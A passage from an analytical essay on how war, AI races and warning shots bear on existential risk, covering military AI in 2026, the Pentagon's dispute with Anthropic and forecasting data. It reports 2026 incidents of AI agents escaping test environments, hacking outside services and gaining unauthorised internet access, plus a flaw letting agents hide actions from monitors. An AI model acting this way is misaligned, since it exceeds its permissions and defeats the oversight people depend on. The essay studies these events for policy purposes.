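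A war would presumably raise enmity, but it might also reduce the number of teams, because governments could merge competing companies into national projects. If five companies with an enmity of 0.5 became two national projects with an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster would fall in every column of the table, so the model doesn't show that war always makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to an enemy victory. Their formula for teams that know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals' still works at those levels. With an enmity of 1.5, it gives the two national projects a 33% chance of disaster, compared with 20% for the original five companies.

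### Assumptions behind the result

The model assumes that making AI safer always slows a team down. This is doubtful for weapons, since an unreliable system can lose a battle, and some safety research makes AI more useful. The model also assumes that one team wins everything and that the teams can't make a binding agreement.

The model's most important assumption for wartime is that each team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. In the model, secrecy makes the race safer by hiding who is ahead. But real secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding faults, so a team might believe its safety level was 0.9 when it was 0.6. The model's result about information does not account for such mistakes.

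Secrecy also has a different effect when rivals are trying to hold back together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a common risk of disaster. In this model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, presumably because neither firm can tell whether the other is also holding back. If so, openness is less useful in a war, because enemies seldom have an agreement to check.

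People don't always behave as such models predict, so *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested paired volunteers. They chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development gave faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all encouraged unsafe choices, so appetite for risk could not fully explain the results. However, the risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster could also kill rivals and bystanders.

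Supporters of racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. *Against racing to AGI* objects that racing makes a rival more likely to race, so a country should not treat its rival's speed as fixed. This is a good argument for restraint in peacetime, but it is much weaker when two countries are at war and each assumes that the other is already going as fast as it can.

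### Military use of AI in 2026

Some armed forces already talk about AI as if they were in such a race. In its January 2026 *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, tells senior officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy doesn't define "alignment", which could mean either agreement between offices or the behaviour of AI systems.

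Under the Pentagon's AI strategy, the armed forces should get the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. Officials must remove obstacles to rapid fielding, including those in testing and certification, and a monthly board can waive requirements that are not in law. A project called Agent Network will develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it. Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy never mentions the ethical use of AI. On the day the department announced the strategy, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok would be available on Pentagon networks, including classified ones.

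A strategy is better evidence of what leaders want than of what soldiers do. The best evidence of actual use comes from courts. *The Volokh Conspiracy's Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026) quotes an appeals court order, which states that the Department of War began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations". The order doesn't identify the operations or describe Claude's role in them.

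The American military has also confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the Iran war and says that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The confirmation is solid evidence that it used AI, but its claim about human decisions is hard to check. Formally, a person makes the final decision whether they review a target for ten seconds or an hour. Planners of the Minab strikes had little time to double-check their targets, according to Common Dreams.

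Other accounts are less certain. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in Iran even after talks with the company collapsed. Adevărul's Romanian article *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

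In Ukraine, jamming has pushed both sides towards autonomy, because a drone that loses its radio link is useless unless it can steer itself. Software lets some drones lock on to a target that a person has chosen and fly the last stretch alone. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Ukraine's security service said that the drones it used against Russian bomber bases in June 2025 could switch to AI guidance if they lost their signal. That is one side's claim, and outsiders can't easily tell how many of the drones depended on AI guidance.

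Other armies are adopting the software too. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* reports that Poland signed a five-year contract for Maven, Palantir's targeting system, on 27 November 2026. The American military and NATO's operational command already use it. Poland's defence minister says that his country will keep all the servers and data, but Poland will still depend on a foreign company for updates.

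In most of these uses, AI analyses information, suggests targets or guides a weapon to a target that a person has picked, which is far from commanding a war. But they show that armies under pressure will give up some human control for speed or accuracy, and the argument that war could lead to loss of control over AI depends on this.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest public dispute over how far military use of AI should go has been between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon's agreement already allowed it to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence. In autumn 2025, the department asked for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous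 warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and the company said that existing law was not written with surveillance by AI in mind.

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. The company refused, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

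Two courts have ruled differently on designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which were made under different laws. In August, a California court ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed. The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law didn't require bad intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the California injunction still blocks the first, broader designation, while the Pentagon may keep Anthropic's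 products out of its own contracts.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, before the court had decided, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. The same day, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that the department no longer used Claude for "war activities".

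In this case, the Pentagon was asking for a contractual right, which doesn't prove that it planned to let Claude kill people without approval. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid using its technology to direct autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance. If so, the department has accepted similar limits from another supplier.

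But the case does offer evidence about secrecy and wartime pressure. The California court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used its model. A developer in that position might never learn that its system had failed in battle. In April, the Washington court refused Anthropic's request to suspend the designation, partly because the judges didn't want to manage military purchases "during an active military conflict", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. War had made the court more cautious about checking the military, even though the dispute concerned a contract rather than an operation.

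The dispute was also an unplanned test of whether an army can remove an AI system it already uses. In early March, the Pentagon decided to remove Claude and set a deadline of 30 September. It evidently could do without one company's chatbot, but it gave itself almost seven months, and switching to another supplier's AI is much easier than doing without AI altogether.

### Permanent rule by a victor

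AI could also permanently disempower people while doing what its owner wanted. Kulveit and colleagues count soldiers' refusal to fire on crowds as a limit on rulers, and such refusals have sometimes helped bring down governments. In October 1989, security forces in Leipzig let about 70,000 protesters march, and the East German government fell within weeks. But when the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing a few months earlier, the government found other commanders who would. A government with automated forces would not need to find commanders willing to act against protesters.

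Winning a war could remove the other main threat to such a government, foreign armies, which ended the rule of Hitler, Pol Pot and Idi Amin. A victor that had disarmed every serious rival, and whose machines could fight for it and watch its population, would have little to fear from abroad or at home. It might even use AI to enforce its founder's wishes after the founder's death, when dictatorships have often been weakest.

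Even so, permanent rule would be very hard to achieve, because a regime would have to keep reducing its risk of falling. A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has only a 13% chance of lasting a century. If automation cut the yearly chance to 0.1%, the regime would have a 90% chance of lasting a century but only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

It would also need to control the whole world, or at least every country able to challenge it. A nuclear-armed state that stayed out of the war could probably avoid conquest, for the reasons Fearon gives. Until machines could run the mines, chip factories and power stations, their workers could still go on strike. These conditions make the outcome much less likely than a victor's dictatorship in one country, which would be terrible but not an existential catastrophe.

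Legal limits on military AI may be weakest when this danger is greatest. In 1942, the American government removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast and held them in camps, and the Supreme Court upheld the removal in 1944. A contract that permits "any lawful use" protects people only as well as the law does, and governments can change the law during a war. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called for firm limits on AI abuses within democracies to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

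### Why control might hold

A war might slow AI development by destroying chip factories and data centres. Armed forces also want weapons they can control, because a weapon that ignores orders may kill its own side or start an unintended battle. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the Pentagon worried about loss of life if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. If an army won't accept an AI that refuses a task, it should be even less willing to accept one that pursues its own plans.

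Nuclear weapons are the most encouraging precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons in Europe with coded locks, called permissive action links, so that neither an ally nor a rogue officer could use one without authority from Washington. These were some of the most dangerous years of the Cold War, so intense rivalry doesn't always stop states from making their weapons safer.

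But military commanders worried that the locks would get in the way when they needed to fire, and American missile submarines went without them throughout the Cold War. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force had set the code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977 to avoid delays. The Air Force has denied this.

A lock for AI would also be harder to build than one for a nuclear warhead. Engineers understand how a warhead works, and it can't learn, copy itself or persuade an officer to unlock it. Nobody can yet inspect a large neural network and confirm what it will do in a situation that its developers never tested. An army that wanted a controllable system could therefore wrongly believe it had one, especially after the system had obeyed every order for years.

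Better control over AI would make it easier for a victor to rule permanently. Perfect obedience in an AI army would protect everyone from misalignment, but it would leave nobody to refuse the ruler's orders. The two dangers therefore need different safeguards. Technical tests can help keep AI systems obedient to people, but only laws, courts and divided command can limit what one person may order them to do.

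## When a catastrophe lowers the later risk

A catastrophe can also leave its survivors safer from the next one. A war might frighten governments into controlling AI, or destroy the factories that make AI chips. The total risk of extinction falls only if that gain is larger than the risk the catastrophe adds by possibly killing everyone itself and by damaging humanity's defences against later dangers.

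### The break-even condition

Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of going extinct later, and a catastrophe comes first that has a 2% chance of killing everyone. Let r be the later risk if there are survivors. The total is then 0.02 + 0.98r, which is below 10% only if

r < (0.10 − 0.02) / 0.98 ≈ 8.2%.

The catastrophe would have to cut the later risk by nearly a fifth just to keep the total risk from rising. The figure for r has to include everything that could still kill the survivors, such as a slow decline after a collapse.

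| Chance that the catastrophe kills everyone | Later risk must fall from 10% to below |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 1% | 9.1% |
| 2% | 8.2% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | Impossible |

This condition covers only extinction, so a catastrophe could meet it and still leave humanity under a permanent dictatorship. It also doesn't count the people the catastrophe kills. Suppose a disaster kills 800 million people, has no chance of killing everyone, and cuts the later extinction risk from 10% to 8%. That cut would save about 150 million of the survivors' lives in expectation, less than a fifth of the number lost. Someone who cares mostly about future generations would weigh this differently, but would still do better to seek the same cut through a treaty or a safety law. Nobody could know in advance that a disaster would meet the condition, so the condition gives no one a reason to cause a disaster or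 let one happen.

Correlation can also be mistaken for cause, because bad governance may raise both the chance of a catastrophe and the later risk. Suppose half of all possible worlds are well governed, with a 10% chance of a catastrophe and a later extinction risk of 4% if none occurs. The other half are badly governed, with a 50% chance of a catastrophe and a later risk of 16% if none occurs. A catastrophe cuts the later risk by a quarter in every world, to 3% in well-governed worlds and 12% in badly governed ones. The later risk then averages 10.5% in worlds that have had a catastrophe and 8.3% in the others. Catastrophes appear to raise the later risk, even though they lower it in every world, because five out of six worlds that suffer one are badly governed.

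The opposite mistake is to credit the catastrophe with lowering the later risk. Worlds that survive a catastrophe may be unusually resilient, in which case their later risk would have been low anyway.

### Warning shots

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable event that reveals a larger danger and could prompt action against it. *Preparing for a warning shot* defines the term more narrowly for AI, as a public display of misalignment that does not end humanity. A warning shot lowers the later risk only if people notice it, attribute it to the right cause, agree on a remedy and keep that remedy in place.

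It is hard to meet all four conditions together. Suppose that each has a 70% chance of holding if the earlier ones do, and that a successful warning halves the later risk from 10% to 5%. All four conditions then hold 24% of the time, so the average later risk falls to 8.8%. That reduction is too small to offset a 2% chance that the catastrophe itself kills everyone. To offset it, each condition would need about a 78% chance of holding. A near miss that kills nobody lowers the total risk if it reduces the later risk at all.

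### Four historical warnings

After Hiroshima, the danger and its cause were obvious. Within about two weeks of the attack, Stalin ordered a faster bomb programme. In 1946, the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work. It wanted inspections to begin before it gave up its bombs, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first, and the talks failed. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the world's stockpile at 300 warheads in 1950 and more than 64,000 in 1986.

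No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Horror at the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki probably helped, but so did fear of retaliation, and historians can't cleanly separate the two. The Soviet Union had begun its bomb programme during the Second World War, so an arms race was likely even without the bombings.

The Cuban missile crisis did more to change policy. On its most dangerous day, according to 80,000 Hours, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace near the North Pole because the northern lights hid the stars from its pilot. The Soviets sent fighters to intercept it, and the Americans sent fighters armed with nuclear weapons to protect it. The pilot turned back before the fighters met. The two countries agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and, two months later, on a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and both the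 hotline and the treaty still exist.

Neither government had understood the whole danger, though. American officials learned only in 1992 that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons during the crisis. Soviet leaders concluded that they had backed down because they were weaker, which gave them another reason to build more missiles. The world's stock of warheads roughly doubled after the crisis before starting to fall.

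The Soviet government tried to hide the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station, but it became known abroad two days later, when workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Soviet officials at first put most of the blame on the operators, and an international review did not give much more weight to the reactor's design until 1992. Even so, governments adopted treaties on early notification and assistance within five months of the explosion. Engineers also modified the remaining reactors of the same type, none of which has had a comparable accident since.

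People drew narrower lessons from Chernobyl than they might have, and a tsunami still caused meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011. The response to Chernobyl also did harm. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and by 1990 the country had closed all its reactors. This made it more dependent on fossil fuels, whose pollution also kills people.

COVID-19 was impossible to ignore, but scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, after three years of talks, but left the hard question of how to share pathogen samples and vaccines for a later annex. The United States had already announced its withdrawal from the organisation. Companies made mRNA vaccines quickly during the pandemic, yet the American health department cancelled about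 $500 million of mRNA vaccine projects in August 2025.

South Korea had learned more from a much smaller outbreak. After a different coronavirus killed 38 people there in 2015, it changed its laws so that officials could approve new tests quickly, and they used this power in the first weeks of COVID-19. The size of a disaster seems to be a poor guide to how well people will respond to it.

Remedies worked best when they did not put any government at a disadvantage to its rivals. A hotline or a safer reactor is useful to a country whatever its neighbours do, whereas giving up nuclear weapons is dangerous if a rival secretly keeps some. Limits on AI could be even harder to achieve. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in a comment on an essay about warning shots, points out that nuclear weapons never made anyone rich, while more powerful AI makes money right up to an unknown point at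 which it becomes catastrophic. A narrow supply chain for AI chips would help with control, as scarce uranium did with nuclear weapons, but developers can also improve AI through better software.

### Delay through lost chips and data centres

A war could also slow AI development without changing anyone's views on AI, by disrupting the supply of chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, nearly all of them at TSMC, and an invasion or blockade could stop production for years. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2020 and did not begin volume production there until late 2024.

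A rough model shows how long a delay such a loss might cause. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, Taiwan makes 90% of new ones, and output elsewhere also doubles yearly. Without a war, a stock of 1 today would grow to 8 in three years. If Taiwan's factories closed at once, factories elsewhere would add 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 in those three years, bringing the stock to 1.7. The next table also shows the effect of better algorithms, assuming that what researchers can get out of the same chips triples each year.

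| What the war destroys | Chips after three years | Delay, counting chips alone | Delay if algorithms keep improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | None | None |
| Half of all AI chips in data centres | 7.5 | 1 month | 2 weeks |
| Taiwan's chip factories | 1.7 | 2.2 years | 10 months |
| Both | 1.2 | 2.7 years | 13 months |

Destroying data centres makes little difference if the chip factories survive. When the stock of chips doubles every year, factories make as many in the next 12 months as exist today. The table leaves out the time needed to replace buildings and power equipment, which could matter more than the time needed to replace the chips.

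Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a shortage, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. The delay from losing Taiwan would therefore be between ten months and a little over two years. But a laboratory could divert chips from serving paying customers to training a new model, so the most advanced systems might be delayed less than the industry as a whole.

Delay lowers the risk only if safety research continues in the meantime. A government at war would probably give the remaining chips to its armed forces, and safety researchers would have to compete with them for computing power. Developers would also keep producing new algorithms. When chip factories reopened, developers could apply several years of these ideas to a sudden supply of chips, and AI might advance faster than it would have without the war.

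The loss could also narrow America's lead over China, which is building its own chip industry. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Without Taiwan, American companies would lose most of their chip supply and might have to compete with Chinese companies on more equal terms. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a smaller lead makes a cautious team more likely to lose the race.

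If the war had a 2% chance of killing everyone, a ten-month delay would break even only if safety work reduced the remaining risk by more than a fifth per year. For a delay of 2.2 years, the threshold would be about 9% per year. Both thresholds would be much lower if the war were very unlikely to cause extinction, but then the extra haste and mistrust after the war could easily matter more than the delay. An agreed pause could provide the same time without a war and leave researchers much better placed to use it.

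### The agent incidents of 2026

Nobody died in the AI incidents of 2026, so they partly test how warning shots work under favourable conditions. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

People noticed, and ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) lists the disclosures that followed. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during testing, a Meta model had hacked another company, and Google's Gemini had hacked three companies in May. Google disclosed its incidents only after The Wall Street Journal asked. Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal that one of its agents had entered a government health statistics portal in June.

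The public may not always find out about AI incidents. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that European law required a report of the Hugging Face incident but may not cover future incidents.

The laboratories responded first. OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks in the summer. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold for longer, but continued smaller runs and evaluations. It said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic said in a post of 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

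On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. Neither company could achieve industry coordination or international cooperation alone.

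Eight days later, OpenAI's monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. During the 11-day pause, it had teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found. It now trains models without live internet access and says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

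The delay was useful but short, and outsiders have not confirmed all the improvements. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. On 17 November, less than seven weeks after training resumed, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company rates the model "High" for AI self-improvement and "Critical", a more serious level, for cybersecurity.

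Governments have done less. In late September, Altman, Amodei and the heads of four other technology companies signed an accord with President Trump that relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes Trump as hostile to anything that could hinder the industry and says he has encouraged companies to police themselves. The same month, Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that senators might not introduce a joint bill before the November elections.

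Those elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus, which plans to investigate incidents quickly and advise Congress. But as of 4 December, AP found no clear consensus on the main ideas for a law. Proposals ranged from mandatory incident reports to a permanent ban on superintelligence. The president could also veto a bill.

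California instead sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, which the state's attorney general called one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory had found the same problem, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

In September, the United States and China agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. Even then, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 13 November, VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade,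 SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent had described plans for the channel without saying whether it was working yet.

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep a human involved in any major military operation. The rule is worth having, but it would not have prevented the Chinese ship incident, because people were involved throughout.

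By early December, the incidents had led to brief pauses, better security at one or more laboratories, and a large political opening, but no binding limit on AI development, either within the United States or between the United States and China. It is also unclear how much the incidents contributed to the political opening. AP reports a September poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, but one poll can't show whether the incidents changed anyone's opinion.

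### Ignored, misread or used to justify a race

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicted that warnings would achieve little, treating COVID-19 as a practice run for AI. He had urged people in the effective altruism movement to push for a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. Millions of people had just died in a pandemic, and only a few researchers wanted to do this work, often with public money. Soares argued that if governments couldn't agree to stop even this research, they would not stop AI, which has enormous commercial support and a danger that is harder to explain.

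One commenter replied that governments had acted on other threats, sometimes before a disaster, by fixing the Year 2000 computer bug, tracking asteroids, and securing Soviet nuclear weapons after the Soviet Union broke up. Another commenter, who worked on British policy during the pandemic, had found officials easy to influence. Soares's own example has also weakened. In May 2025, Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The order falls far short of a global ban, and a later president could reverse it, but it is more than the "approximately nothing" that Soares saw in 2022.

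A defender of Soares answered that controlling AI would require governments to do better than they ever have, so their past successes at easier tasks are little reassurance. The disagreement is therefore partly about what AI safety requires. Chernobyl is an encouraging precedent if mandatory audits and incident reports would be enough, but the failure of nuclear control after Hiroshima is a closer match if every major power has to halt work on more capable systems for decades.

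People can also misread a warning they have noticed. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that earlier AI warnings failed because even experts disagreed about what was happening. The 2026 incidents have already caused such a dispute. Biddle compares the tests to a guided missile that veers off course after people launch it, and other critics blame lax security at the companies. Many researchers instead see evidence that AI systems will pursue goals nobody gave them. Better containment would address a failure of control or security, but unintended goals would also call for changes in how companies train models. If developers fix only the misbehaviour their monitors catch, the misbehaviour their monitors miss will remain.

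The most worrying possibility is that a warning convinces governments that AI is powerful and they need more of it. After Shenzhen, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In the earlier example, all four conditions held 24% of the time. If warnings in the other 76% of cases sped up the race and raised the later risk from 10% to 12%, the average later risk would be 10.3%, so even a warning that killed nobody would do slightly more harm than good.

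Soares may have been too pessimistic about how companies would respond to a warning. One commenter on his essay suggested that laboratories might slow down, perhaps by a couple of years, even without a change in policy. Another cited a prediction market that gave only a 7% chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. The events of 2026 have arguably had that effect, though the resulting pauses lasted only weeks.

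It is too early to judge governments' response. A commenter who works on institutional reform wrote that activists normally expect major legislation to take six to ten years, with many failures before it passes. There may be less time than that with AI, which is a reason to prepare remedies before the next warning. The strategist Thomas Schelling had suggested a hotline between Washington and Moscow years before the Cuban missile crisis, so the two governments had a simple proposal ready when they wanted one.

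## How forecasters divide catastrophe from extinction

Whether a catastrophe raises or lowers the total risk depends heavily on the chance that it kills everyone. Forecasters seldom give that chance directly, but anyone who has estimated both catastrophe and extinction has implied it:

P(extinction | catastrophe) = P(extinction) / P(catastrophe)

A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 2% chance of extinction implies that one catastrophe in five would end in extinction.

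The division works only if both forecasts cover the same cause and the same period, and if every extinction also counts as a catastrophe. Much of the public debate about AI doesn't meet these conditions. People in the industry often give a "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. But Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Dividing one person's p(doom) by another's chance of catastrophe would give a meaningless number.

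### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best source of matching forecasts for catastrophe and extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and 80 experts, most of whom specialized in particular dangers such as AI and nuclear war.

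*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the forecasters deliberated. Superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online within their own type. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated the questions and revised their forecasts again. The organisers also offered prizes for good written arguments. Because rewarding accuracy on the long-range questions could have meant waiting until 2100, those questions used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting what the other participants will forecast.

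The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Even the Black Death and the Mongol conquests may not meet this threshold, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains. The tournament counted a fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction, even if some people survived. It attributed deaths from a nuclear winter to nuclear weapons.

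A very slow decline could in principle end in extinction without killing 10% of people in any five-year period, but not by 2100. If less than 10% of the people alive died in each five-year period, more than a billion would be left at the end of the century, even if nobody had children. Any extinction by 2100 would therefore include a catastrophe, so the division is valid.

The next table gives the median forecasts for 2100. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the forecasts for AI and pathogens, and a separate post by the Institute reports those for nuclear weapons. The last column divides the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe.

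| Cause | Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Implied share ending in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |

AI experts thought an AI catastrophe was almost six times as likely as superforecasters did, but the two groups' forecasts imply similar chances that such a catastrophe would end in human extinction. They seem to disagree mainly about whether AI will cause a catastrophe in the first place.

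For nuclear weapons, the experts' chance of catastrophe is only twice as high, but their implied share is nearly four times as high. The Institute suggests that the groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of nuclear conflict. This can't be the whole explanation. Even the largest war Xia and colleagues modelled reaches the 10% threshold only through famine, so a dispute over whether nuclear winter happens at all should have affected the catastrophe forecasts too. The groups may instead have disagreed about how severe the worst winters could be.

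Superforecasters also thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The teams' written arguments help to explain this. A nuclear war would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and nobody would have much reason to bomb the Arctic tundra or small Pacific islands. Some forecasters similarly argued that an AI would gain little from hunting down millions of people in remote places. Others replied that an AI might want to stop people from shutting it down, or might use up resources that people needed to live. In either case, the AI could carry on after the first disaster, whereas a nuclear arsenal would eventually be used up.

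An AI-enabled war could count as either a nuclear or an AI catastrophe. If an AI's false alarm started a nuclear war, people would die from bombs and famine, so the nuclear shares are the better guide. The AI shares are more relevant to a war in which armies permanently lose control of their AI systems. The superforecasters' figures imply that a global catastrophe caused by AI is about ten times as likely to end in extinction as one caused by nuclear weapons.

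### What the shares leave out

The implied share of catastrophes that end in extinction depends on the date. For AI, it is 1% by 2030, 4% by 2050 and 18% by 2100 among superforecasters, and 6%, 22% and 25% among AI experts. Both groups evidently expected later AI disasters to be deadlier, presumably because the systems would be more capable. Subtracting the 2050 probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from the 2100 probabilities gives a rough share for the second half of the century of 25% for superforecasters and 27% for AI experts.

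The tournament doesn't count extinction after 2100. If a war in 2090 caused a collapse and the last survivors died in 2150, it would record a catastrophe but no extinction. The shares therefore mostly leave out cases where survivors dwindle for generations or die in a second disaster much later.

The questions also don't cover permanent disempowerment or unrecoverable collapse unless the population falls below 5,000. A bloodless AI takeover, for example, would not count in either the catastrophe or the extinction forecasts. The chance that a catastrophe leads to an existential catastrophe of any kind should therefore be higher than the chance that it leads to extinction, but the tournament doesn't show how much higher.

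Newer surveys don't fill these gaps. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters about nuclear weapons killing at least 10 million people by 2045. The tournament's threshold for a catastrophe was about 80 times higher, so these results can't replace its catastrophe figures. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something equally bad. But "equally bad" can include disempowerment without mass death, so these answers can't be paired with a forecast of catastrophe.

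### The chance of a great-power war

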